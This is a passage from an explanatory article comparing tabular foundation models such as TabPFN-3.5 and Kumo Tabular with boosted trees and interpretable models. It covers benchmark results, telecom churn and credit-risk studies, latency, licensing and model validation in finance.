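$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 rating points means an expected win rate of 64 per cent, and a lead of 400 means 91 per cent. Only differences between ratings matter, so TabArena gives a random forest with default settings a rating of 1000. Ratings from different leaderboards aren't comparable.

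Boosted trees were still strong when the leaderboard opened in 2025. CatBoost ranked first when each model used its single best configuration, which agreed with what McElfresh and colleagues had found. Averaging several tuned versions of each model, known as ensembling, put a neural network called TabM first and LightGBM second. Foundation models could not yet run on every dataset, but TabPFN won by a large margin on the 33 datasets small enough for the version available then (up to 10,000 training rows).

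By September 2026, foundation models could run on all 51 datasets, and Prior Labs reported that every entry in the top ten was either a foundation model or an automated system that combines many models. TabPFN-3.5 had a rating of 1866, against 1404 for LightGBM, the best of the boosted trees after tuning and ensembling. That gap implies that TabPFN-3.5 would win about 93 per cent of their matches. Its lead over the best boosted trees was even larger on the 15 largest datasets, which have 10,000 to 100,000 training rows, at almost 700 points.

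A different model has since taken first place. Qu and colleagues report that the largest Kumo Tabular model led the 97 entries on the leaderboard of 19 October 2026 with 1962 points, ten more than a foundation model called LimiX-2. The two are practically tied, since each won about half of their matches. The best tuned trees and conventional neural networks were more than 300 points behind even the smallest Kumo Tabular model.

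The people who run these comparisons have a stake in the results. Prior Labs sells TabPFN, and NVIDIA makes both Kumo Tabular and the processors that such models run on. Frank Hutter, one of TabArena's original authors, is a founder of Prior Labs. All four people listed as TabArena's maintainers in June 2026 had worked on either TabPFN-3.5 or Kumo Tabular by that autumn. NVIDIA's team also used parts of TabArena to check Kumo Tabular during development, which could inflate its score there, although it also came first on five benchmarks the team had not used this way. TabArena's code and results are public, and rival companies would have good reason to expose a rigged comparison. A bias large enough to produce a 300-point gap therefore seems unlikely, but a ten-point lead isn't a good reason to change models.

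### How large the lead is

A model can get a very high Elo rating by being slightly better on almost every task. On a benchmark of 101 numerical prediction tasks, Kumo Tabular's average rank was 1.8 and LimiX-2's was 5.0, but their errors were within 1 per cent of each other on 59 of the tasks.

TabArena therefore also reports improvability, the percentage by which a model's error would fall if its user could switch to the best model for each dataset:

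$$\text{improvability}=100\times\frac{e-e_{\text{best}}}{e}$$

When there are two classes, the error $e$ is 1 minus the AUC. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The last column of this table shows approximate errors, converted from the improvability figures that Prior Labs published in September.

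| Model | Elo | Improvability | Error if the best model's is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1866 | 7.0% | 108 |
| RealMLP (neural network), tuned and ensembled | 1474 | 14.3% | 117 |
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | 1404 | 16.4% | 120 |
| CatBoost, tuned and ensembled | 1394 | 16.1% | 119 |
| XGBoost, tuned and ensembled | 1352 | 17.1% | 121 |
| XGBoost, default settings | 1203 | 20.1% | 125 |

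Moving from LightGBM to TabPFN-3.5 reduces the error by a tenth, from about 120 to 108. If a lender's boosted trees have an AUC of 0.80, a reduction of that size would raise it to 0.82. The model would then rate the defaulter as riskier in 82 of 100 random pairs of one borrower who defaults and one who repays, up from 80. This gain is modest, but hours of tuning and ensembling reduced XGBoost's error by only about 4 per cent compared with its default settings.

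Results vary a lot between datasets, and a few easy datasets can distort these averages. If one model has an AUC of 0.998 and another has 0.999, the first has an improvability of 50 per cent, although hardly any firm would notice the difference. Prior Labs found that two such datasets, one on Polish company bankruptcies, accounted for most of the gap in improvability between TabPFN-3.5 and a version of TabFM, Google's rival model.

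The best model on average can be a poor choice for a particular table. On 94 biomedical datasets in *TabBioMed* (2026), the foundation model TabICLv2 had an average rank of 8 among 21 models, but its rank on individual datasets ranged from first to last.

### Predicting the future and predicting for strangers

Every dataset in TabArena has a random split, because the benchmark excludes tables for which that would be wrong. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what this leaves out with two practitioners, Alice and Bob, who have the same table of transactions. Alice is looking for fraud among past transactions so that investigators can follow it up. The transactions she wants to check come from the same period as the ones with known labels, so a random split imitates her task well. Bob wants to stop fraud as it happens, so he needs a temporal split, because his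 model will only score transactions that are newer than its training data.

If Bob used a random split, he would overestimate his model. Suppose a gang buys gift cards from one shop for two weeks in May. A random split puts some of those purchases in the training data and others in the test data, and the model catches the test purchases because it was trained on the others. In live use, it would have no examples from the gang when the first purchases came in. Alice would underestimate her model if she used a temporal split.

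Grouped splits deal with a similar problem. If a lender has made several loans to each borrower, a random split will put loans to the same person in both the training and test data. The model can then do well partly by recognising people from details such as their postcode and employer. That test is fine if the lender only wants to score repeat customers, but misleading if it plans to lend to new ones. A grouped split keeps all of a borrower's loans on the same side. The groups could also be shops, hospitals or countries. When Purucker and colleagues replaced the grouped splits of two datasets with random ones, the correlation between the old and new model rankings was only 0.49 for one dataset and 0.60 for the other, where 1 means no change.

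Benchmarks were slow to include temporal data. Rubachev and colleagues drew attention to this gap with TabReD, a benchmark of eight datasets, none of which met TabArena's criteria. Purucker and colleagues later introduced BeyondArena, a broader benchmark of 142 datasets with between about 100 and one million training rows each. It uses random splits for 103 datasets, temporal splits for 21 and grouped splits for 18.

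### Where the older models still win

BeyondArena's first results, from June 2026, cover three foundation models and eight conventional ones. The foundation models did best on small tables and on random splits. They trailed tuned conventional models on temporal and grouped splits, and on tables with more than 100,000 training rows, many columns, or categorical columns with many distinct values.

These categories of weakness overlap. Of the temporal datasets, 57 per cent had over 100,000 rows, compared with 8 per cent of the others. Tables with many columns also tended to have many rows. When Purucker and colleagues analysed all of these properties together, only having more than 100,000 rows and having a grouped split had a statistically significant link with poor results for foundation models. On the 120 smaller datasets, foundation models were competitive on most kinds of data. So Bob's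 problem in June probably had more to do with the size of his table than with the passage of time.

Foundation models were significantly better than every other model on half of the 142 datasets, and at least one of them matched the best conventional model on another fifth. They clearly lost on the remaining 42. The comparison may be slightly unfair to conventional models, since the researchers could try only 25 random combinations of settings for each, compared with 200 in TabArena. Four of the ten authors worked for Prior Labs, but they still published a list of cases where its models lost.

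Prior Labs tried to fix these weaknesses in TabPFN-3.5 by adding artificial tables whose test rows come from different groups than their training rows, and tables with more columns and more varied categories. The new model ranked first overall on BeyondArena in September. Tuned neural networks still had the highest ratings on grouped, temporal and large datasets, but by smaller margins than before. On tables with up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best conventional models on both grouped and temporal data.

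The result for grouped data depends on whether the table includes the group identifier, such as a customer number. BeyondArena normally removes this column when rows in the same group can have different labels, but Prior Labs kept it for its own models. This raised TabPFN-3.5 from sixth place to first on grouped datasets of up to 100,000 rows, and from ninth to fourth when larger datasets were included.

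Prior Labs argues that removing the group identifier puts foundation models at a disadvantage. Conventional models can still benefit from the groups during tuning, because their validation data also come from separate groups, whereas a foundation model uses all the labelled rows as context and has no tuning stage. The argument is reasonable, and a firm could also keep the column. But Prior Labs tested whether the identifier improves conventional models at their default settings only, so its own model may have benefited more than the tuned models it was compared with.

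The October leaderboard shows the same weak spots. Qu and colleagues report that the largest Kumo Tabular model came first overall on BeyondArena and third on temporal splits, only three points behind TabPFN-3.5. On grouped splits it came fourth, behind tuned and ensembled versions of RealMLP, TabM and LightGBM. On tables with more than 100,000 training rows it came ninth, behind TabPFN-3.5 and seven tuned entries that included both neural networks and tree ensembles. Qu and colleagues attribute these weaker results to the pretraining tables, which had at most 60,000 rows and no groups or time order.

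RealMLP and TabM are neural networks trained from scratch on each table, like those in the 2022 experiments. Researchers have improved such networks a great deal since then. On the grouped tables, where foundation models have the most trouble, both finished ahead of every boosted-tree ensemble. LightGBM is still a strong choice for such data, but boosted trees are not the most accurate models there either.

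### Predicting which customers will leave

The measures in these benchmarks, such as AUC, don't show how much money a firm would gain from a better model. Polas (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models vs Tuned Gradient Boosting for Telecom Churn*, examined how firms decide which customers to contact with an offer to keep them from leaving. An earlier study had found that foundation models predicted these departures, called churn, far better than boosted trees did, but it had left the trees at their default settings. Polas tuned the trees on the dataset where that study had found its largest gain, and the foundation model's lead shrank by about a third.

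Polas, of Jahangirnagar University, compared four foundation models with tuned versions of LightGBM, XGBoost and CatBoost on five public telecom datasets. The main measure was the expected profit from a campaign that offers a discount to the customers with the highest scores. A customer who stays is worth 200 units, the discount costs 10 and each contact costs 1. Contacting someone who was about to leave and accepts the discount earns 189. Contacting a loyal customer loses 11, because that customer takes the discount but would have stayed anyway. Contacting someone who leaves regardless loses 1. On average, 30 per cent of the customers who were about to leave accept the discount.

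Three of the datasets come from real operators. The table compares TabPFN-3.5 with LightGBM, the best of the boosted trees on all three. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Customers | Share who left | Extra profit with TabPFN-3.5 | Brier score, LightGBM | Brier score, TabPFN-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
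| Cell2Cell (US) | 51,047 | 28.8% | 1.9% | 0.187 | 0.183 |
| Iranian operator | 2,836 | 15.6% | 7.6% | 0.031 | 0.011 |
| Orange | 50,000 | 7.3% | 14.3% | 0.064 | 0.062 |

The gains on the first two datasets were statistically significant, but the gain on Orange was not after correcting for the number of comparisons, even though TabPFN-3.5 was ahead in all ten splits. The Orange gain looks large in percentage terms because the campaign earned so little to begin with, but it was only 0.08 units per customer, less than half the gain on Cell2Cell. On the two remaining datasets, which are fictional teaching examples, TabPFN-3.5 was ahead by 1 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. None of the 20 planned comparisons significantly favoured boosted trees.

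On the small Iranian dataset, the foundation model cut the Brier score by two thirds. On the two large ones, it cut the score by about 2 per cent, and neither model was much better than a constant guess. Predicting the average probability of 28.8 per cent for every Cell2Cell customer would give a Brier score of 0.205. LightGBM improves on that by 9 per cent and TabPFN-3.5 by 11 per cent. The table evidently lacks most of the information that determines whether these customers leave, and a better model can't supply it. An operator might gain more from recording why people call its helpline than from replacing its boosted trees. Even so, Polas estimates that the small improvement on Cell2Cell would be worth about 175,000 units per campaign to an operator with a million customers.

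The choice of foundation model also mattered. On Orange, TabICLv2 and the older TabPFN-2.5 yielded slightly less profit than LightGBM, but the differences were not significant. TabICLv2 also underestimated the departure rate by 2.1 percentage points, against a true rate of 7.3 per cent. A campaign that used its probabilities to decide whom to contact lost 15.7 per cent of the profit available from its ranking, compared with 8.2 per cent for LightGBM. Recalibrating TabICLv2 on separate data reduced this loss to 7.5 per cent or less. TabPFN-3.5's average prediction was within 0.2 percentage points of the true rate on every dataset.

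Results in credit risk are similar, according to Polas's summary of a study by Baesens and colleagues. TabPFN-3 ranked first across 14 loan-default datasets, but it only narrowly beat the best boosted trees, and it underestimated the average default rate. A lender that switched to TabPFN-3 and kept its old threshold would therefore approve some applicants it should refuse.

Polas drew the test customers at random from the same pool as the training customers. A telecom operator wants to predict who will leave next month, so all the models could be less accurate in practice. The datasets also have well under 100,000 rows, the range in which foundation models are strongest. A tuned neural network or LightGBM may still be more accurate than a foundation model for a payments company with millions of transactions and new merchants every day.

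## Why firms still start with boosted trees

Boosted trees are still a sensible first model for many firms, even though they are no longer the most accurate. They train in minutes, make predictions in about a millisecond on an ordinary processor, and cost nothing to license. Their speed in live decisions and manageable cost on very large tables are likely to remain advantages. Boosted trees also benefit from staff experience and established approval procedures, but mostly because firms adopted them first.

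"Default" can mean that firms use boosted trees most, that developers try them first, or that a new model has to beat them. A bank could be running fifty boosted-tree models built years ago while its developers start every new project with a foundation model. Inside a firm, a new model has to beat the one already running, while on benchmarks it now has to beat foundation models and, for some kinds of table, tuned neural networks.

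### How widely firms use them

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, found that gradient boosting made up 32 per cent of the AI use cases reported by 118 firms. Transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, came second with 10 per cent. The firms reported every use of AI, including those that have nothing to do with tables, so boosted trees probably made up a larger share of the models that score rows of a table.

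These figures are rough. The same firms reported that foundation models made up 17 per cent of their use cases, which does not match the share reported for transformers, even though most foundation models are transformers. This may be because third-party and proprietary models counted as a separate model type.

The mix had changed by the next edition, published on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that generative AI accounted for 56 per cent of reported systems, so boosted trees and everything else made up at most 44 per cent. If boosted trees kept their 2024 share of the models that are not foundation models, they would make up about 17 per cent of all systems. That is only a guess, because generative AI and foundation models are not quite the same category. The regulators also caution against comparing the two surveys directly, since the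 respondents and scope differed.

Boosted trees could make up a smaller share of firms' AI systems even if firms hadn't replaced them. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that the share of systems with a high business impact fell from 16 to 7 per cent between the surveys, while their number rose. The total number of reported systems must therefore have more than doubled, and most of the new ones were evidently less important. Few firms are handing customer decisions to AI agents, either. No more than 9 per cent used them, or planned to within a year, for sensitive activities such as initiating payments or approving customer outcomes.

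Outside the UK, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 75 per cent of the financial firms it surveyed had adopted classical machine learning, a broad category that includes boosted trees, and 71 per cent had adopted generative AI. More than half were at least piloting AI to detect fraud or model credit risk. These surveys measure what firms use, but their developers might try something else first today. That choice depends more on what each model costs to build, run and get approved.

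### Training time and prediction time

Boosted trees are fast to train. In 2016, XGBoost could train 100 trees on a million rows in just over a minute. The default settings are good enough for a first attempt, since hours of tuning improve the model only slightly.

However, foundation models don't need training on the firm's own table. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 beat AutoGluon, an automated system that combines many models, by 130 Elo points on TabArena and took a fifth of the time. For a developer with a small table and access to a graphics processor (GPU), training time is no longer a good reason to start with boosted trees.

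The advantage of boosted trees is much clearer once the model is in use. *Pocket Foundation Models* (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) measured latency, the delay before a model returns its predictions, across 153 datasets. The trees ran on a single processor core and the foundation models on a data-centre GPU.

| Model | Hardware | Average latency | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | Processor core | 1.2 ms | 0.876 |
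| LightGBM | Processor core | 1.4 ms | 0.872 |
| TabICLv2 | GPU | 151 ms | 0.908 |
| TabPFN-2.6 | GPU | 327 ms | 0.902 |
| LimiX | GPU | 448 ms | 0.900 |

Stripe allows up to 100 milliseconds for its whole fraud decision, so the 2-millisecond limit that Tanna and colleagues give for fraud scorers doesn't apply everywhere. But even the fastest foundation model in this table would miss Stripe's limit. Other decisions can wait longer. Someone applying for a loan online wouldn't notice a delay of 151 milliseconds, which makes Tanna and colleagues' claim that no credit score can wait that long hard to believe. A telecom operator choosing customers for next month's campaign could leave the model running overnight.

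Newer foundation models can avoid much of the delay by caching, or processing the labelled rows once and storing the results. With a cache, TabPFN-3.5 scores new rows in well under a second, and its Fast version is about three times quicker on a single row. But the GPU still reads the cache for every prediction, and the cache grows with the number of labelled rows. A model with 100 small trees follows 100 short paths for each prediction, whether it was trained on a thousand rows or a million. Low latency is therefore likely to remain a good reason to use boosted trees for card payments, though it matters little for most lending and marketing decisions.

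The size of the table matters more widely. Above 128,000 labelled rows, TabPFN's computing time grows with the square of the number of rows:

$$\frac{t_2}{t_1}=\left(\frac{n_2}{n_1}\right)^2$$

Going from 250,000 rows to a million therefore takes 16 times as long. Boosted trees take about four times as long, because the time needed to build each tree grows in proportion to the number of rows. TabPFN-3.5 is also designed for at most a million rows, so a payments company with a billion past transactions would have to leave out 99.9 per cent of them. Foundation models tend to lose their lead in accuracy on tables this large, so a firm would pay more for a model that may be no better.

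Boosted trees also avoid the expense of new hardware, because they run on computers that financial firms already have. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, just over half of financial firms spend less than $100,000 a year on AI, and 39 per cent of traditional financial institutions run it on their own premises or on a local cloud.

### Licences and outside suppliers

XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are free for commercial use under open-source licences. Prior Labs releases the code for TabPFN-3.5 under a licence of this kind, Apache 2.0, but the model's weights have a separate licence. The code can't predict anything without the weights, so a firm's lawyers have to check both licences. Prior Labs also offers more capable versions, called Plus and Thinking, through its online service. A firm that uses them there has to send its customers' records to another company.

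Firms know less about models they buy than about models they build. In the 2026 UK survey, Wraight reports, 77 per cent of respondents said they had deep knowledge of their internally developed AI systems, but only 24 per cent said so of third-party ones. For third-party systems, 81 per cent relied on vendor assurances and contracts. A lender that trains its own boosted trees has all their training data and can retrain them after finding an error in a column. If a foundation model has a systematic flaw from its pretraining, the lender can only work around it or wait for the supplier to fix it. This is a lasting reason to prefer boosted trees, though a weaker one when the supplier publishes its pretraining method in detail, as NVIDIA did for Kumo Tabular.

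Many firms accept this dependence. Third-party systems made up 53 per cent of high-impact AI systems in 2026, up from 35 per cent in 2024. SAP, whose software many large companies use for orders and accounts, has its own tabular foundation model, SAP-RPT-1. Boosted trees have long been the convenient choice, but a company that already keeps its tables in SAP's software might find it easier to use SAP's model than to hire someone to train boosted trees.

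### Approval procedures and staff skills

Most of a lender's approval procedures were written for older models. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026) notes that cautious risk departments and traditional validation methods are slowing firms' deployment of AI. In the 2026 survey, 54 per cent of respondents had difficulty applying their model-risk rules to vendors' models. Validators can more easily approve a new version of a boosted-tree model that the firm already uses, because they have seen one before.

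Some validation tests favour boosted trees for poor reasons. Firms told the Bank of England in 2024 that they assess a model's complexity partly by its number of parameters. TabPFN-3.5 has 220 million, while LightGBM's default model has at most 3,100 leaf values. But TabPFN's parameters were fixed before it received any of the firm's data, so their number is a poor guide to how closely it will fit noise in that data. Other tests can work against boosted trees. A tree's output jumps whenever a feature crosses a cut-off, so the model may fail a check for sudden changes in the score. A validation team that tested how every model behaves on later data and unusual cases would have less reason to prefer boosted trees because they are familiar.

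The advantage that boosted trees get from staff skills is also mostly inertia. In the 2024 survey, firms ranked a lack of talent second among the non-regulatory constraints on AI, after the safety and robustness of the models. The shortage favours boosted trees for now, because many data scientists already know how to tune and monitor them. But a foundation model that works well without tuning takes less expertise to set up. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance suggests that generative AI may have spread quickly because providers package it ready for use. If tabular foundation models are packaged the same way, a shortage of skilled staff could become a reason to abandon boosted trees.

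### Ready-made explanations

In the 2024 survey, 81 per cent of the firms using AI had some method of explaining their models, and over half had three or more. The most common were feature importance (72 per cent), which ranks features by their overall effect on a model, and Shapley values (64 per cent).

Boosted trees are convenient to explain because XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost can all calculate Shapley values with TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm that uses the structure of the trees. With most other models, the software has to score many altered copies of each case, which takes longer when the model is slow. A GPU can score the copies in large batches, and Prior Labs points to research on interpreting its foundation models. So foundation models can also be explained with Shapley values, but this takes more computation.

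A firm that replaces its model also has to redo everything built on the old model's explanations. For example, a lender that sends reason codes to refused applicants has to check that the new model's codes are accurate and that the wording still makes sense. This expense can delay a switch to a better model, but the lender pays it only once, so it isn't a reason to reject the better model permanently.

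### Distilling a foundation model into boosted trees

A firm may be able to get some of a foundation model's accuracy without running it in live decisions. In distillation, a developer trains a small, fast model (the student) to imitate the predictions of a larger one (the teacher). Tanna and colleagues at Lexsi Labs used foundation models as teachers and boosted trees as students. The teacher's probabilities can be more informative than the actual outcomes, because they distinguish a borrower who was likely to default from one who defaulted despite a low risk.

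The method fails if the teacher labels rows that are already in its context, because it can copy the correct labels from there. In one example, it gave the correct class a probability above 99.9 per cent. To prevent this, Tanna and colleagues split the training rows into five parts and had the teacher label each part with only the other four in its context.

With loan D, one of the high-ratio defaults in the table of eight, in the context, the teacher would give it a default probability close to 1, which adds nothing to the recorded outcome. Without D, three high-ratio loans remain, two of which defaulted. A teacher that followed the simple rule $(k+1)/(n+2)$ would then give D a probability of 0.6, and the student would learn that D was a risky loan but not a certain default.

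The student learns from the real outcomes too. If $s$ is its log-odds for a row, $s_T$ the teacher's log-odds and $\ell$ the log loss on the actual outcome $y$, a simplified version of what it minimises is

$$0.7\,(s-s_T)^2+0.3\,\ell(y,s)$$

The full version gives more weight to rows on which the teacher was moderately uncertain.

The best single-teacher result came from distilling TabICLv2 into XGBoost. The student had an average AUC of 0.882 and a latency of 1.9 milliseconds, about 80 times faster than its teacher. It closed only about a fifth of the AUC gap between ordinary CatBoost, at 0.876, and TabICLv2, at 0.908. Tanna and colleagues emphasise that the student kept 96.5 per cent of the AUC of the best teacher on each dataset, but CatBoost already had 96 per cent of TabICLv2's AUC.

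The student beat CatBoost on 51 per cent of the datasets, by an average of 0.021, and lost by an average of 0.010 on the others. Its average gain was 0.011 on datasets with 21 features or fewer, but only 0.001 on those with more. On an advertising dataset with 1,558 features, CatBoost had an AUC of 0.978, compared with 0.972 for the teacher and 0.950 for the student.

The paper's abstract describes the CatBoost baseline as tuned, but in the experiments every boosted-tree model used the same fixed settings on all datasets. The student's error, measured as 1 minus the AUC, was about 5 per cent lower than CatBoost's. Tuning and ensembling improved XGBoost by about 4 per cent on TabArena, so a properly tuned CatBoost might have matched the student. Each result also comes from a single run.

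In a smaller experiment on five datasets, Tanna and colleagues trained small neural networks as students. Those that learned from real outcomes alone had an average AUC of 0.863, against 0.829 for those that also imitated the teacher. Trees may respond differently, but a firm that tries distillation should compare the student with the same model trained and tuned without a teacher. Distillation looks most useful for a payments company with a strict time limit and a table with few columns. A lender that can wait a second for a score could use the foundation model itself, since distilling it would lose most of its advantage.

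## Models that can be read directly, and what they cost in accuracy

Boosted trees are easy to fit and run, but a model made of several hundred trees is hard to read. Of the models people can read directly, the most accurate is usually the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which adds up one curve per feature. Its AUC is within 0.002 of the best boosted trees on three well-known lending datasets, but much lower than theirs on some other business datasets.

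### Fitting, running and reading

A validator can't look at a boosted model's trees and see how the score changes as income rises from 20,000 to 60,000. A default LightGBM model has 100 trees, and income can appear in any of them, often below tests on other features, so its effect can vary with the applicant's debts, age and employer. Software can plot the effect for one person or average it over many.

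In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) treats such models as black boxes, a term she uses for any model that is proprietary or too complicated for a human to comprehend. She also cites the psychological finding that people can handle only about seven items at once. By that standard, even one tree with 31 leaves is too much to handle.

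### Scorecards and rule lists

A small model can be readable even if boosting built it. In the three-tree model of the eight loans, two trees tested only the debt-to-income ratio and one tested only time in the job. Added together, they give a high ratio 1.53 more log-odds than a low one, and a long time in the job 0.39 more than a short one. Multiplying these numbers by ten and rounding them produces a points scorecard:

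| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| High debt-to-income ratio | 15 |
| Low debt-to-income ratio | 0 |
| Long time in job | 4 |
| Short time in job | 0 |

If $P$ is an applicant's total, the probability of default is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,0.96-P/10}}$$

An applicant with a high ratio and a long time in the job gets 19 points and a probability of 0.72, the same as the three trees give. A loan officer can add up the points on paper and see that nothing else counts. The officer can also see that a long time in the job adds four points of risk, and ask why.

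Developers usually get the points from logistic regression, which gives each feature a fixed weight, after dividing features such as income into bands.

A rule list is a series of if-then statements in which the first one that applies determines the score. "If the ratio is high, 0.75; otherwise, 0.25" is a rule list for the eight loans. Rudin's main example uses three rules about age and past crimes to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Rudin reports that this list is as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use and that requires more than 130 factors. But three rules and an "otherwise" allow only four scores, so a lender that wanted to refuse slightly fewer applicants might find no threshold that does so.

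### The explainable boosting machine

An EBM works like a scorecard with curves instead of points. In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, wrote this kind of model in a form equivalent to

$$s(x)=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{(i,j)\in S} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

For a classifier, $s$ is the log-odds and $\beta_0$ is a constant. Each curve $f_j$ shows how much feature $j$ adds to $s$ at each of the feature's values. The set $S$ contains a few feature pairs, and each $f_{ij}$ is a grid of numbers readable as a heat map.

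The curves come from boosting, with each small tree restricted to one feature. Even if hundreds of trees use income, they add up to a single curve for income, so the software can keep the curve and discard the trees. It then looks for pairs of features that explain some of the remaining error and adds the best few. It also shifts each curve so it averages zero over the training rows. A value above zero then means higher risk than average, and a developer can delete a curve without biasing the other predictions.

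*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes the resulting explanations of individual predictions as exact. The graphs are the model, so anyone can reproduce a score by reading one number off each graph and adding the numbers up.

Some EBMs are too large to read in full. Caruana and colleagues also built a model of hospital readmissions that had 3,956 features and 4,456 curves and grids. They showed the six largest contributions for each of three patients rather than the whole model. A lender whose model used thirty features could read every graph, but one that used thousands of columns bought from a data broker would have too many to read.

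### How a reader finds a wrong curve

In the mid-1990s, a project in American healthcare tested whether models could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate system that learned readable rules found that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

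The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which was so effective that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. If a hospital had sent them home because of their low risk scores, they would have missed the treatment that lowered their risk.

The researchers knew several ways to correct how the neural network handled asthma. They chose logistic regression instead because they couldn't tell what else the network had learned.

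Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. Their model had 46 curves and 10 of the 1,035 possible feature pairs. A doctor can check whether each graph in such a model goes in the expected direction. The graphs showed a lower risk for patients with asthma, as before, but also for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspected these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the old neural network had probably learned the chest-pain pattern too, without anyone knowing.

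A developer can fix the asthma curve by setting it to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Removing the asthma column and retraining may be less effective, because the new model could learn part of the same effect from related features such as wheezing.

A curve with an odd shape can be as informative as one that slopes the wrong way. The heart-rate graph showed no patients between 40 and 120 beats per minute, because the data recorded normal rates as zero. The age graph had small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, warns that jumps at round numbers almost always come from human behaviour or policy. If a lender's curve jumped at an income of exactly 30,000, the cause might be an old approval rule.

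Whether a curve is wrong depends on what the model is for. Caruana considers the unrepaired pneumonia model good for a health insurer, which needs to predict deaths under the care patients receive. Similarly, suppose a lender has approved people with a past bankruptcy only after a long interview. Those borrowers may default less than average, so the curve would show bankruptcy lowering the risk. This is a reasonable forecast while the interviews continue, but it would become dangerous if the lender replaced them with the model's score.

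Test data wouldn't reveal the problem, because the test patients with asthma received intensive care too. Learning the pattern improves a model's AUC, so repairing the curve makes its measured accuracy slightly worse. Someone who knows the subject therefore has to notice the problem in the graph, and only experiments can show how often people do.

### Monotone constraints and depth limits

A firm that wants to keep its boosted trees can make them more predictable with a monotone constraint, which forces the score to move in only one direction as a feature rises. For a constraint that a higher debt-to-income ratio $d$ can't lower the risk, the guarantee is

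$$s(d',z)\ge s(d,z)\quad\text{whenever } d'>d$$

where $z$ stands for all the other features, held fixed. The software rejects splits that would break the rule and limits the leaf numbers further down the tree. Since every tree obeys the constraint, their sum does too.

If the lender in the eight-loan example had required that more time in a job never raise the predicted risk, the algorithm would have rejected the third tree's split and used the debt-to-income ratio again. The scorecard would then not have included the four suspicious points.

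The guarantee covers every possible applicant, including people unlike anyone in the training data, but only when no other feature changes. Paying off a loan and closing the account may change several features at once, so a customer's score could still get worse. The constraint also doesn't limit the size of an effect, so the risk could stay flat up to a ratio of 40 per cent and then jump.

A constraint would only partly have solved the asthma problem. It could have stopped asthma from directly lowering the predicted risk, but the model still would not have learned from the data to raise the risk for asthma. Someone would also have had to think of asthma beforehand, and nobody in the 1990s project had thought of chest pain. Rudin puts models with such constraints at the lightly constrained end of a spectrum, far from fully transparent ones.

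If each tree is limited to one test, the model can be drawn as one curve per feature. Allowing two tests in a row adds pairs of features, as in an EBM, but the model can use far more pairs. With the 46 pneumonia features, it could use any of the 1,035 pairs, whereas Caruana and colleagues kept ten. XGBoost's default depth limit allows combinations of up to six features, which no ordinary graph can show. A depth limit makes a model readable only if the limit is very strict and the table has few columns.

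### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that organisations should use readable models for decisions that deeply affect people's lives, instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) accepts black boxes only where they are absolutely necessary, and expresses doubt that they ever are. Some of the claims supporting this position are stronger than others.

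Rudin claims that on structured data with meaningful features, complex models are often no more accurate than simple ones. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped the team much more than the choice of algorithm, because it exposed errors in the data. Benchmarks can't refute this part of the argument, since they test models on fixed tables. But a firm could get this benefit without deploying the readable model, by using it to find the errors and then training boosted trees on the corrected data.

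Rudin also argues that explanations of a black box must be wrong, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. If a simpler model imitates the black box correctly 90 per cent of the time, its explanations are wrong in the other 10 per cent, and nobody knows which cases those are. Even a model that imitates the black box well can use different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race because race mattered in the linear model. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlations with age and criminal history.

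This is a strong objection to imitation models, but not to every explanation. The statement "The model does not use postcodes" can be completely accurate while leaving out almost everything about how the model works. Splitting a prediction into contributions also requires no second model, so the 90 per cent argument doesn't apply to it directly.

Rudin's complaint that explanations leave out too much is harder to answer. Her example is an image classifier whose highlighted areas look almost the same whether they are meant to show evidence for a husky or for a flute. With tabular business data, a reader who learns that income added 0.4 to the log-odds still can't tell what a slightly higher income would have done. An EBM's income curve shows this, provided that income isn't also part of a pairwise term.

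Another claim is that readable models make it easier to account for facts that aren't in the database. COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, so judges have to factor that in themselves, and some may not know that the score leaves it out. Similarly, a loan officer with a letter from an applicant's new employer needs to know whether the score already reflects the new job. A list of the model's inputs would show this, even for boosted trees. A scorecard would also show how many points other employment facts are worth, which gives the officer some idea of how much to adjust.

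Finally, Rudin points out that complicated models invite clerical errors. If staff enter 130 answers by hand, with a 1 per cent chance of getting each one wrong, the chance of at least one error is $1-0.99^{130}$, or 73 per cent. But this is an argument against long questionnaires, because an EBM with 130 hand-typed inputs would have the same problem, and boosted trees that take ten columns from a bank's own records would mostly avoid it.

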